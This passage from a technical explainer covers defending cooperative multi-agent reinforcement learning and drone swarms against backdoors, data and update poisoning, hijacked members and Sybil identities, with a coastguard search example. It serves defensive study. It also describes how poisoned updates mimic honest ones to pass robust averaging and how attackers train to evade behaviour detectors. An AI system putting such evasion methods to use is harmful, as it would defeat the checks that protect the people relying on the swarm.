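SHINE reconstructs the trigger and then retrains the policy to ignore it. In single-agent games, this took almost seven hours, compared with 35 minutes for BehaviorGuard. BehaviorGuard also recovered more of the performance lost to team backdoors triggered by sequences of actions, similar to the one in BLAST (about 95%, compared with 84% for SHINE).

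The method needs records of clean behaviour, which someone who downloads a policy may not have. Replacing an action with the usual one for that time step is also better suited to a game that always starts in much the same way than to a search at sea. Yu, Yin and colleagues have not yet tested the method against attackers who train the backdoor to keep its distortion small.

### Sharing model updates instead of data

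In federated learning, each round starts from a common model. Every member trains its copy on its own data, sends back the new weights or the changes, and receives the combined result. This lets drones learn from one another's experience without sending hours of video by radio, but it also gives each member a way to change every other member's network.

In *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology*, Pacheco, De Vos and colleagues (2024) simulated 15 small robots that learned to predict one another's paths. Each robot trained a network with 2,848 weights and submitted those weights to the swarm, which averaged the submissions whenever seven had arrived. Instead of using a central server, the robots kept the shared model on a blockchain, a ledger that every robot copies. A single robot sending random weights between −0.5 and 0.5 stopped the shared model from converging.

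Pacheco and colleagues added three protections:

- **Outlier rejection.** The swarm rejects a submission if its weights differ from the last shared model's by more than 0.05 on average. The usual difference was 0.01.
- **Ranking.** The swarm measures how far each of the seven accepted submissions is from the shared model. The one at the median distance ranks first, and the two furthest from that median rank last.
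- **Tokens.** Robots start with 21 tokens and pay five for each submission. The top five get back more than they paid, the bottom two get back less, and a rejected robot gets nothing. A robot with fewer than five tokens cannot submit.

Random weights between −0.5 and 0.5 differ from any fixed model by at least 0.25 on average, five times the rejection threshold, so outlier rejection works well against them. Even with seven robots sending random weights, the final prediction error hardly changed, although the swarm completed fewer updates.

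Robots that resubmitted the previous shared model passed the threshold and slowed learning. The token system reliably penalised them only when there were three or fewer. If the seven submissions come from randomly selected robots, three hostile robots cannot form a majority. Four would form one in 2.6% of rounds, and five in 10%.

Cleverer robots did no training and guessed the next update by adding random changes of the usual size to the current model. They gained more tokens than honest robots, especially when there were three or more of them. They could later use the reputation these tokens gave them to submit harmful updates together, though Pacheco and colleagues did not simulate that step.

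### What the median can and cannot do

Suppose ten of the coastguard's drones each send an update for one model parameter. Nine send 1 and a hijacked drone sends −100. The average is (9 − 100)/10 = −9.1, so one drone has reversed the direction of learning. The median is still 1. With plain averaging, the hijacked drone can produce any result, such as an average of −5 by sending −59. Giving the drones' updates different fixed weights doesn't solve this, and *GuardFed* (2025) cites a proof that no linear combination of updates can tolerate even one Byzantine member.

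Robust averaging replaces the mean with a rule that limits the influence of extreme values, such as taking the median of each weight separately. *Hierarchical Federated Graph Attention Networks for Scalable and Resilient UAV Collision Avoidance* (2025) reports collision rates of at most 6% under attack for a drone system that uses such a rule, compared with more than 40% for plain averaging. The system also isolates attackers within regions, so the averaging rule may not account for all of the improvement.

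An attacker can still move the median without sending an extreme value. In the example below, three hostile drones copy the lowest update from seven honest drones.

| Honest drones' data | Honest updates | Honest median | Median under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0.94, 0.96, 0.98, 1.00, 1.02, 1.04, 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Different | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All the hostile updates fall within the range of the honest ones, so there is no basis for rejecting them as outliers. The attack moves the median ten times further when the honest drones disagree more, and the attacker can repeat it every round. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) showed that poisoned updates designed to resemble honest ones can get past nine robust averaging rules.

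Hostile members can also exploit rules that treat an update as trustworthy because it is close to others. If three hijacked drones send identical updates, each has two perfect matches, while honest drones with different footage have none. *ProDiGy* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) therefore multiplies two scores for each update. The first is high if the update is reasonably close to many others, not counting its very nearest and furthest neighbours. The second measures how much the update and its nearest neighbours vary, and is zero for a group of identical copies. In image-classification tests where members held very different data, ProDiGy kept the model useful in cases where other rules failed. Hostile members could raise the second score by adding some variety to their updates, so the coastguard should test for this.

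### Honest drones in different places

Drones that train in different places will send different updates even if none has been compromised. *Domain-Aware Hierarchical Federated Learning for UAV Swarms Across Heterogeneous Environments* (2026) gives the example of drones that move between urban, forest, rural and lake areas. Detectors based on distances between updates often raise false alarms under such conditions, according to *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025).

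If nine of the coastguard's drones film sandy inlets in sunshine and the tenth films a rocky headland in fog, the tenth drone's update may differ from the others as much as a hijacked drone's would. Taking the median then discards what the team most needs to learn. However, *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) notes that some backdoor attacks became less effective as members' data grew more varied.

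Swarms without a server are also vulnerable if each drone averages only its neighbours' updates. A few hostile drones can surround one victim and outnumber its honest neighbours, even if most of the swarm is honest. They can also send different updates to different drones. To prevent this, *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (Li, Bhujel and colleagues, 2026) has all members agree on one common set of updates before averaging. With $N$ members, $F$ of them hostile, this requires $N \ge 3F + 1$. A swarm of ten can tolerate three hostile drones, because the common set then contains at least seven updates, of which at most three are hostile.

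In a test with ten members classifying small images of clothing, hostile members gave their training images false labels. When the data were evenly spread, accuracy was 89% both with and without the attack. With very uneven data, it was 69% without the attack and 68% with it, so the uneven data reduced accuracy far more than the attack did. Under attack, accuracy fell to 55% for a method that averages only neighbours' updates, and to 35% for that method's worst-affected member.

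The trust scores that Li, Bhujel and colleagues use to weight updates also penalise sudden changes, so a drone that flies from a beach into fog may lose influence. They have not yet tested the scores against attackers who adapt to them. One round of training took one to four hours on a Raspberry Pi, so drones with similar hardware would have to train between missions.

### Diagnosing a poisoned model

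Engineers may still be able to find signs of poisoning in the finished model. Asadi, Rădulescu and Nowé (2025) present a method for this, called PADEX, in *Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms*. They simulated drones that form groups to observe points of interest, and generated 10,000 solutions showing which groups worked best. They trained a model to predict the best group from the drones' positions, and then poisoned its training data with false positions and poor groupings.

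PADEX compares the clean and poisoned models using SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Suppose a model gives a group a score of 0.5 without any positions, 0.7 with drone A's position, 0.6 with drone B's, and 0.9 with both. Adding A's position raises the score by 0.2 if it comes first and by 0.3 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 0.25. B's is 0.15. A poisoned model may rely on quite different positions from a clean one.

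Poisoning 40% of the data reduced accuracy from 91% to 63%. Asadi and colleagues conclude that the effects become visible above 10% poisoning, but their statistical test on 100 samples supports a higher threshold. The difference in SHAP values was not significant at 20% poisoning (p = 0.26), but it was at 30% (p = 0.0005) and 40% (p = 0.0007). The smugglers in the coastguard's threat model can influence only 1% of the images, which is below both thresholds.

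PADEX also needs a model known to be clean. The coastguard could use its last trusted version, but legitimate new data would also change the SHAP values. A large difference is therefore a reason to inspect the new data, not proof of an attack, and the inspection should focus on the inputs whose influence changed most.

### Safeguards for data, simulators and model files

Each drone should sign its recordings as it makes them, so that later changes are detectable. Signing does not protect against staged scenes. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise distinguishes corrupting the collection of data from altering stored records. For example, the smugglers could sail an innocent boat with a red stripe past the drones on every mission. The coastguard's staff would correctly label it harmless, and the network may learn that any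 boat with a red stripe is harmless. To check for this, the coastguard can add common markings to images of known smugglers' boats and test whether the network still reports those boats. It can also limit how many images of any one boat enter the training set.

The coastguard can check the simulator by replaying a sample of training episodes on a separately installed copy and confirming that the same actions and random numbers produce the same states and rewards. The sample should include many episodes from early training, when a mixed attack of the kind Liu and Lai describe would have to intervene most often. Recalculating rewards from the logged states takes so little computation that the coastguard can do it for the whole run.

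A digital signature on a model file can show whether the file was changed after signing, but not whether the contractor planted a backdoor before signing it. Random tests are also unlikely to reproduce a trigger made of several exact movements. For a policy this important, the coastguard should obtain the training code and data, check both for tampering, and then retrain the policy in-house.

Shared updates need a check before they reach the drones. *When Agentic AI Meets Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2026) describes systems that accept updates only from drones that meet trust and relevance conditions, average them within small groups to contain a compromised member, and keep a tamper-evident log. The coastguard can add a test on images that it filmed itself and never used for training, with separate results for beaches, headlands and fog, because an overall average could hide a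 failure in one of them. If a new model fails, the drones keep the previous one, and engineers can use the log to repeat the averaging, leaving out each drone's update in turn, to find which one caused the failure.

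## Hardening the policy by training

If the coastguard retrains its policy in-house to rule out a backdoor, it can use the same training to prepare the drones for attacks. In adversarial training, an attacker disturbs the team while it learns, so the team earns most by learning to cope. The goal is to solve a max-min problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right].$$

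Here $\pi$ stands for all the members' policies together, $\alpha$ for any attacker that the threat model allows, and $s_0$ for the situation at the start of a mission. The inner part finds the most damaging attack on a given policy, and the outer part picks the policy that does best against the worst attack on it. Suppose one policy finds the boat in 95% of searches under jamming and 55% with a hijacked drone, while another finds it in 72% and 70%. The max-min rule picks the second, although the first has the better average.

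### One training loop

Solving the inner part exactly would mean training a new attacker to full strength after every small change to the policy, so training methods settle for an attacker that is only roughly the worst. One example is WALL, the training method in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It starts from a StarCraft team that has already learned to play without interference, then repeats these steps:

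1. Every member chooses its action as usual.
2. A planner, which is a network that predicts how the battle will develop, estimates how much an attack would lower the team's expected reward if it began now or at any of the next 19 time steps. The more damaging an attack would be now compared with later, the more likely it is to start.
3. When the attack starts, the attacker picks one member at random and replaces its action with the one that lowers the team's expected reward most.
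4. The attacker works out which teammates would change their behaviour most to make up for the loss. It replaces their actions in the same way for the next three time steps.
5. The team updates its networks with an ordinary cooperative algorithm, as if the interference were part of the environment. The planner learns from the same records.

The unattacked members learn to cover for those that suddenly fail. In one battle, they moved in to protect the attacked units, and the team won.

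### When no policy is best in every situation

The max-min problem may have no solution unless it averages over starting situations. Han, Su and colleagues (2022) prove this in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* with a game that has two members and two states. The members earn a reward of 1 for choosing the same action in state 1 or different actions in state 2. In either state, choosing the same action moves them to the other state, while choosing different actions leaves them where they are. The attacker can make either member perceive the wrong state. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100 in total.

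| Joint policy | Worst case from state 1 | Worst case from state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same action in state 1, different in state 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always different actions | 0 | 100 |
| Always the same action | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Same or different with equal probability | 50 | 50 |

The policy in the top row earns 100 from either state when there is no attacker, but 0 when an attacker swaps the two states. To guarantee 100 from state 2, the members must choose different actions from each other whatever they perceive, and then they earn 0 from state 1. So no policy is best from both states. Similarly, a Nash equilibrium, in which no participant can gain by changing only its own policy, can fail to exist because what is stable in one state may conflict with what is stable in another.

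Han and colleagues instead look for the policy with the highest worst-case reward averaged over the starting states. They prove that such a policy always exists when the numbers of states and actions are finite. If the game starts in state 2 nine times out of ten, always choosing different actions scores 90 on this measure, and choosing at random scores 50.

The defender has to choose the weights for this average. If the coastguard weights each type of weather by how often it occurs, fog will get little weight, but the smugglers can wait for a foggy night. The weights should reflect the conditions the smugglers would choose.

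To find such policies, Han and colleagues train each member alongside an attacker that alters what the member perceives. In a task where members must spread out to cover landmarks, their team scored −401 under attack. A team that had trained with a standard algorithm under the same attackers scored −538, and one that faced no disturbance in training or testing scored −389. The attackers came from Han and colleagues' own training runs, so the test did not cover unfamiliar attacks.

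### Who should play the attacker

Two older methods, M3DDPG and ROMAX, train each member on the assumption that all its teammates may act against it. They would prepare each coastguard drone for nine hostile teammates, although the threat model has only one. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) compared several such defences in StarCraft. A hostile teammate rarely lured the hardened units away, but those units no longer concentrated their fire on one enemy and still lost.

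Preparing separately for every possible combination of hostile drones is also impractical. A swarm of ten has 1,023 combinations with at least one hostile member, and training on all of them gives the policy too little practice with each.

The Wolfpack paper compares several training methods across six StarCraft battles. The table gives average win rates. The learned attackers used for testing came from separate training runs, so none of the trained teams had met them before.

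| Attacker during training | No attack | Random actions | Evolved single-member attacks | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Random actions | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| One attacker fitted to the team (RARL) | 92.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| Population of attackers (RAP) | 94.7% | 86.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| Evolved population (ROMANCE) | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
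| Wolfpack (WALL) | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

Training against one fitted attacker lowered performance in normal play by six points and gave no protection against random interference. Training against a varied population of attackers gave better results in both conditions. Against Wolfpack, however, even training against the evolved population helped slightly less than training with random interference, probably because the population's attackers strike one team member at a time.

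WALL's 93.6% against the evolved attacks is more impressive than its 93.4% against Wolfpack. It was trained on Wolfpack attacks, though not from the attacker used in the test, while the evolved attacks were of a kind absent from its training. But every attack in the table replaces members' actions for short periods, so the results do not show how well WALL would perform against false sensor readings or a member that stays hostile throughout, as in Adversarial Minority Influence.

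Teams became most robust when the training attacker was less harmful than it could have been. Picking the first victim at random produced stronger teams than picking the most damaging one, because the team met more varied situations. In a battle with eight team members, attacking three helpers gave the best results, while attacking four disrupted the team too much for it to learn well.

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), from the laboratory that developed Wolfpack, argue in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that attackers which only try to lower expected reward, as Wolfpack does, may never disrupt the interactions between members. Their attacker repeatedly splits the team into two groups. It blanks out the readings that reveal most about the other group, and changes actions so that the groups no longer coordinate. In one example,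 where a single member was split from a group of seven, it blanked out the readings that showed the other seven. Lee and colleagues report that training against this attacker improved robustness to a range of attacks and to missing members. Robustness to missing members would be useful to the coastguard, because its drones will drop out with flat batteries more often than smugglers will disable them.

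### The cost in normal performance

Hardening can make a policy do worse when nobody is attacking, as engineers often expect, but recent results suggest that the loss can be small. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, trained four simulated robots that share one policy to reach their goals on a small grid without blocking one another. The share of robots that reached their goals fell from 95.8% without an attack to 2.5% under the worst of 21 attack settings.

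| Training | No attack | Worst attack setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 2.5% |
| Adversarial | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Adversarial, then smoothed | 95.0% | 77.5% |

The adversarial version trains on some altered observations and penalises the policy if its action probabilities change much when an observation changes within the budget. The smoothed version adds a term that rewards the policy for choosing the same action under random noise. Smoothing gained only 2.4 points on average across all 21 settings, so it helped mainly in the hardest ones.

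Ahmed made two choices that other teams could copy. First, Ahmed calculated the training perturbations on a frozen copy of the original policy. When they were instead calculated on the policy as it changed, the policy soon stopped exploring and settled on nearly fixed actions. The tests, however, attacked the hardened network directly, so its success doesn't depend on the attacker using the wrong network. Second, Ahmed kept the version of the policy that scored best under attack on separate test layouts. Picking the version with the best results without attacks usually returned an earlier, more fragile one.

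Hardening may still have harmed performance in ways these figures don't show. The robots and the StarCraft teams both had easy tasks, succeeding at least 95% of the time before hardening. A team can become slower or more cautious at an easy task and still succeed. The coastguard should therefore compare search times as well as success rates before and after hardening, using searches that the original team sometimes fails.

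### Updating a belief about each teammate

A fixed response to teammates must be a compromise between trusting honest ones and resisting hostile ones. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) lets members adjust their response during the mission. Each member has a hidden type $\theta_i$, which is 0 if the member is honest and 1 if it is hostile. The others start with a prior probability for each type and revise it as they observe more.

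Suppose a drone earns 10 by relying on an honest neighbour, 0 by relying on a hostile one, and 6 by working alone. The neighbour is hostile in 10% of missions.

| Rule | Neighbour honest | Neighbour hostile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every neighbour as hostile | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Always rely on the neighbour | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Rely on it unless it is probably hostile, once the type is clear | 10 | 6 | 9.6 |

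If the neighbour is hostile with probability $p$, relying on it is worth $10(1-p)$, so the drone should start working alone when $p$ exceeds 0.4. Game theorists call a solution based on the prior alone *ex ante*, and one based on the updated belief *ex interim*. Li, Guo and colleagues prove that the *ex interim* solution eventually does at least as well as the *ex ante* one against a worst-case attacker, because the belief converges on the neighbour's true type.

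Each member would need to know the others' policies to update its belief exactly, so a neural network estimates the belief from that member's own history. During training, the attacker learns faster than the team, so it stays close to its strongest as the team slowly changes. In a StarCraft battle, this method earned 25% more reward than the best alternative, averaged over several kinds of disturbance. In two simpler games, the advantage was about 6%. Against worst-case hostile members, the teams did as well as teams that were told each member's true type.

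The method assumes that at most one member is hostile and that its type doesn't change during an episode. The guarantee also holds only in the long run. A hijacked drone that behaves normally until it reaches the right inlet gives its neighbours no earlier evidence that it is hostile, and the boat may have gone by the time it acts.

### Limiting how much members depend on one another

A hostile member can mislead others only to the extent that they respond to it. MIR3, the method that *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* proposes, therefore reduces this response without any attacker in training. It subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step:

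$$r_t - \lambda\, I(\mathbf{h}_t; \mathbf{a}_t).$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the members' histories and their actions, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a drone's only information is its neighbour's last turn, which is left or right equally often. The mutual information is 1 bit if the drone always copies the turn and 0.19 bits if it copies three times in four. With $\lambda = 0.1$, always copying is worthwhile only if it earns at least 0.08 more reward per step than copying three times in four.

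Under certain conditions, maximising MIR3's penalised reward provably raises a lower bound on normal and worst-case performance combined. But a higher bound does not show how well a team will perform, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from experiments. In six StarCraft tasks, teams trained with MIR3 withstood a worst-case hostile member better than teams trained against attackers. The teams received extra units to replace the hostile one, so the loss of one unit's help does not fully explain why the other teams were defeated.

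The team also tested MIR3 on ten e-puck2 robots, using the same gathering task as the Adversarial Minority Influence trial. With hostile behaviour in the group, MIR3 earned 14% more reward than the best alternative, and the honest robots gathered without being lured away. In this task, training with MIR3 took 3% longer than training without a defence, while the other defences took two and a half to five times as long.

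The penalty applies to everything in a member's history, including its own sightings. When $\lambda$ was too large, members stopped using their histories, and performance collapsed both with and without an attack. Small values of $\lambda$ slightly improved normal performance. The MIR3 paper acknowledges that direct training against an attacker may work better when a team faces one or a few threats. The coastguard's threat model has one hijacked drone, but it could be any of ten, so the coastguard would have to try both the penalty and direct training.

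### Certifying a smoothed policy

Unlike a passed test, a certificate rules out every attack within stated limits. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add random noise to the members' observations 10,000 times at each step, and every member takes the action that its network chooses most often. If this action has a probability of at least $p_A$, and the runner-up has at most $p_B$, member $n$'s action cannot change under any perturbation smaller than

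$$d_n = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a drone that chooses north 80% of the time and east 20% has a limit of 0.084, while one that splits 60 to 40 has a limit of 0.025.

The guarantee weakens as the team grows because the least robust member sets the limit for everyone. With these two drones, the team's limit is 0.025, and a third drone could lower it but not raise it. Each limit is also estimated from a sample, so it has a small chance $\alpha$ of being wrong. With $N$ members, the chance of at least one error can reach $N\alpha$ at every step. Over $T$ steps there are $N \times T$ tests, so ten drones, 1,000 steps and $\alpha = 0.01$ give 10,000 tests and up to 100 expected errors.

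Dividing $\alpha$ by the number of members controls the error at each step, but makes it harder to certify any of them. Mu and colleagues instead control the expected share of certificates that are false, and apply a more lenient test to members whose actions hardly affect the team's reward. Members that fail the test get no certificate, so the result may cover only part of the team.

As with the voting certificate for messages, certifying that an action will not change does not show that the action is good. Mu and colleagues therefore also calculate a guaranteed minimum for the total reward. Whenever they cannot certify a member's action, they follow both its first and second choices, then take the lowest reward among all the resulting runs. Three uncertified members create eight combinations in one step, so ten such steps could create about a billion runs, although the search can abandon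 some early. In a game with four members, one team's guaranteed reward was 19.4 with little noise and 14 with more. Another team's was −20 at every noise level, so a certificate can hold for a policy that performs badly.

The certified perturbations were tiny. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the limits for teams of two and four were between 0.031 and 0.038, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. If a change of 0.038 were spread evenly over a pursuit drone's 1,452 inputs, each input would change by 0.001, far less than the 0.05 budget in the earlier toy example. A drone that decides ten times a second would also have to run its network 100,000 times a second. Ahmed calculated similar limits but used them only to check how smooth the policy was, because the robots ran the ordinary policy and the certificate covers only the smoothed one.

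### Robustness, resilience and ordinary tuning

All the methods so far aim mainly at robustness during a disturbance, not at resilience after it. If $u$ is a disturbance and $s_u$ is the state in which it leaves the team, Li, Mao and colleagues define the two as

$$J_{\text{robust}} = \mathbb{E}_{u,\,s_0}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, u \text{ active}\right], \qquad J_{\text{resilient}} = \mathbb{E}_{u,\,s_u}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, \text{no disturbance}\right].$$

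Some team policies recover well from unusual positions but cannot move precisely while noise continues, while others hold steady under noise but fail if they start from a scattered formation that was rare in training.

Their 82,620 experiments covered 18 tasks in four simulated environments, which they built around real robots or data: robot hands, quadcopter swarms, traffic lights and power grids. They varied 15 training settings one at a time, producing 34 versions of the training, and ran each version five times. They evaluated every version 27 times: once without a disturbance, and then during and after each of 13 disturbances. Six disturbances altered observations, six altered actions, and one changed physical conditions such as mass. The observation and action disturbances ranged from random noise to learned attacks, and affected one member or all of them.

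Under mild disturbances, the teams that cooperated best were usually also the most robust and resilient, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more severe. Robustness to altered observations was a poor predictor of robustness to altered actions or physical conditions. Robustness to a small disturbance affecting all members was also a poor predictor of robustness to a large one affecting a single member.

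These teams had all trained without disturbances, so the comparison does not directly measure how well adversarial training against one kind of attack protects against others. Evidence on that is mixed. The 2023 Bayesian-game paper reported that teams trained only against hostile actions also resisted altered observations. However, the 2025 study, which shares several authors with that paper, cites the same method as an example of robustness that did not carry over. The coastguard should not assume that a policy hardened against a hijacked drone will also withstand false satellite positions.

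Choosing the best training settings for each task improved cooperation by 53% on average, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%, without any attacker in training. Li, Mao and colleagues appear to have chosen the settings using the same scores they reported, so some of the gain may be luck. Still, the settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm in nine of the 18 tasks. They also raised robustness by 66% in teams that already used ERNIE, a defence that penalises sensitivity to disturbances. It is therefore worth tuning the settings before hardening a policy and keeping them afterwards.

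Some of the best settings go against common practice:

- **Which version to keep.** Robustness and resilience can keep changing after normal performance has levelled off. Keeping the version with the best combined score worked better than keeping the last one.
- **Learning rates.** The critic should learn faster than the policy, though most software gives them the same rate.
- **Reward estimates.** Two standard techniques for steadying these estimates, GAE and PopArt, often did harm. They did help in a separate benchmark of simulated bodies, so the advice depends on the task.
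- **Shared policies.** Members with different jobs should have separate networks. A shared network learns to expect teammates that behave as it does, and a disturbed teammate does not.

Measuring resilience takes little extra work. The coastguard can save the drones' positions and remaining battery charge at the end of each simulated attack, then start new searches from that saved state with the attacker switched off.

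## Detecting and excluding hostile members

A hardened policy can limit the harm a hijacked drone does, but the drone stays in the team and can try again. To stop it, the other members have to notice the problem, agree on which drone is responsible and stop relying on it. An attacker can interfere at every stage, for example by behaving normally at first, creating fake members to vote or accusing an honest drone.

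### Predicting what a teammate will do

Cars can find a liar by comparing sensor features, but a hijacked drone may send nothing false, so its teammates have to judge its behaviour. In 2023, Kazari, Shereen and Dán, in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had each member of a trained team learn to predict its teammates' actions. An observer's network takes the observer's own observations so far and gives a probability for every action that a teammate might take next. When the teammate acts, the observer compares the probability of that action, $a$, with that of the likeliest one:

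$$z_t = \log \frac{p_t(a)}{\max_{a'} p_t(a')}.$$

Suppose a drone expects its neighbour to fly north with probability 0.6, fly east with probability 0.3 and hover with probability 0.1. Flying north scores 0, flying east −0.7 and hovering −1.8. The drone averages its neighbour's recent scores and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold. If the drone had given all three actions equal probability, each would score 0, so a drone that cannot predict its neighbour's action does not count any choice against it.

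Kazari and colleagues graded the detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random attacked run as more suspicious than a random clean one. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. When the attacker controlled one member's actions, the AUC was at least 0.98 in all four tasks. The AUC ranged from 0.87 to 0.999 against Lin and colleagues' observation attack. In a ten-unit StarCraft battle of up to 150 time steps, the detector took fewer than ten steps on average to detect an attack, with almost no false alarms.

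A drone that sets a velocity has a continuous range of actions to choose from. For such teams, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, predict a normal distribution instead of separate probabilities. If the prediction is right, the score for an action made up of $d$ numbers has a mean $m$ of $-d/2$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ of $d/2$ in every situation. The observer can therefore add up departures from the mean over time:

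$$c_t = \max\left(0,\ c_{t-1} + \frac{m - z_t}{\sigma} - w\right).$$

For a velocity with two components, $m = -1$ and $\sigma = 1$. If the allowance $w$ is 0.5, a drone that keeps scoring −2.5 adds 1 to the sum at each step and passes a threshold of 5 on the sixth step. A normal drone's sum tends to fall back to zero. A second sum tracks scores that are too high, in case an attacker follows the prediction unnaturally closely.

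### Attackers trained to stay unremarkable

Kazari and colleagues also trained attackers with access to the detector, which lost reward when the detector gave them suspicious scores. In three of the four tasks from 2023, attackers that were harder to detect did less harm. In the fourth, where five members collect food on a grid, one attack did as much harm as an unrestricted attacker, but the detector caught it only about 20% of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the members' observations may have had too little in common, or that the task needed such exact cooperation that a small deviation ruined it. The coastguard's search has both problems, because the drones are far apart and a hijacked drone only has to skip one inlet to undermine the search.

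The 2025 paper concludes that only attacks with very limited impact can go undetected. Its figures are less reassuring when each attack's harm is compared with the harm done by the strongest attack on the same task.

| Task and attack | Harm, as a share of the strongest attack's | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a ball, small changes to actions | 9% | 0.58 |
| Carrying a load on legs, small changes to actions | 32% | 0.67 |
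| Team chase (World Comm), random actions | 66% | 0.68 |
| Moving a ball, attacker trained to evade the detector | 61% | 0.88 |
| Strongest attack, all four tasks | 100% | 0.99 or more |

Random actions in the team chase did two-thirds of the maximum harm, yet the detector was not much better than guessing.

Results also depend heavily on the kind of attack. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) looked for hostile traffic signals in simulated road networks where the signals exchange learned messages. The detector summarises each signal's behaviour, adds statistics about how it uses its neighbours' messages, and flags the signals that differ most from the rest. With 10% of 100 signals hostile, the AUC was 0.98 when the hostile signals stayed on one phase. Averaged over several proportions of hostile signals, the AUC was only 0.57 when the attacker inverted sensor readings and 0.54 when the attacker added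 random noise. A simple check for unusual readings did better in both cases. Murimi also told the detector how many signals were hostile, which an operator wouldn't know. Even in the best case, about a quarter of the signals it flagged were honest.

The more drones monitor each other, the more likely a false alarm becomes. If each of ten drones monitors the other nine, and each has a 1% chance per mission of wrongly flagging any given neighbour, there is a 60% chance that some honest drone gets flagged. Requiring two observers to agree reduces this to about 3%. Both figures assume independent errors, but a gust that pushes one drone off course may lead all its neighbours to flag it. Kazari and colleagues counted an attack as detected after a single member's alarm. That rule is too lenient for exclusion, because a hijacked drone could have any honest one removed.

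A score is also more likely to cross its threshold by chance at some point during a long mission. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents tests that remain valid however long the monitoring lasts. For situations that change over time, these tests need the policy that members should be following. The coastguard's drones all have that policy, but they don't have one another's camera images, so they can't work out exactly what a teammate should do.

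### Agreeing without naming the liar

Sometimes a team can tolerate hostile members without identifying them. If members only need to agree on a number, such as the boat's position along the coast, each can repeatedly discard the extreme values it receives from its neighbours and average the rest with its own. The best-known rule, W-MSR, resembles the robust averaging of model updates. Each member assumes that at most $F$ others are sending false values. It discards up to $F$ values above its own, starting with the highest, and up to $F$ below, starting with the lowest.

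Suppose a drone's own value is 5, its neighbours send 4, 5, 6 and 100, and $F = 1$. The neighbour sending 100 is hostile. The drone discards 4 and 100, then averages 5, 5 and 6 to get 5.33. A plain average would be 24. If the hostile neighbour sends 5.9 instead of 100, the drone discards 4 and 6 and gets 5.3, so a false value that it keeps does little harm. But if a second hostile neighbour sends 100 in place of the 6, the drone discards only one 100 and the average is 36.7.

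According to *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023), the rule can tolerate $F$ liars only if each member has at least $2F + 1$ neighbours and the network is $(2F+1)$-connected, meaning that it stays in one piece if any $2F$ members drop out. Tolerating one liar therefore takes at least three neighbours per member, and tolerating three takes seven. If the coastguard's drones are in a line along the coast and each can reach only the next one on either side, they have at most two neighbours each and can't tolerate any liars.

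Even a well-connected network can fail to reach agreement. Take two groups of five drones, with every drone linked to its whole group and to one partner in the other group. This network is 5-connected, but if one group starts at 0 and the other at 10, every drone discards its partner's value as the extreme one. The groups then never agree, even though every drone reports its true value. The full theory therefore uses a stricter condition, called robustness, which also depends on how the links are distributed. Links keep changing in a moving swarm, so some versions of the rule combine all the links that appear within a limited period, but a sparse swarm may still have too few.

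The rule also suppresses accurate reports. The group's value can't reflect a change until at least $F + 1$ honest members have measured it themselves, so the others would ignore a lone drone that has found the boat.

### Members that do not exist

Any limit on the number of hostile members depends on counting each machine only once. In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many members. In a team with nine honest drones, five false identities make up more than a third of the members, and ten make up a majority.

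Wardega and colleagues prevent false identities by having a central authority issue every robot's identity before deployment. The coastguard can do the same, because it owns all ten drones. Swarms open to strangers' robots have no such authority. Some researchers instead use radio signals to detect false identities, since several "robots" transmitting from the same spot are probably one machine. Another option is to require money or some other resource for each identity.

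### How tokens make lying costly

A blockchain can keep track of those costs without a central server. *Toychain* (Pacheco, Strobel and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple version for robots. The robots collect reports into blocks, and each block includes a code calculated from the previous block, so changing an old report breaks the chain. Approved robots take turns creating blocks, a low-power method called proof of authority. Every robot runs the same program, called a smart contract, on the recorded reports.

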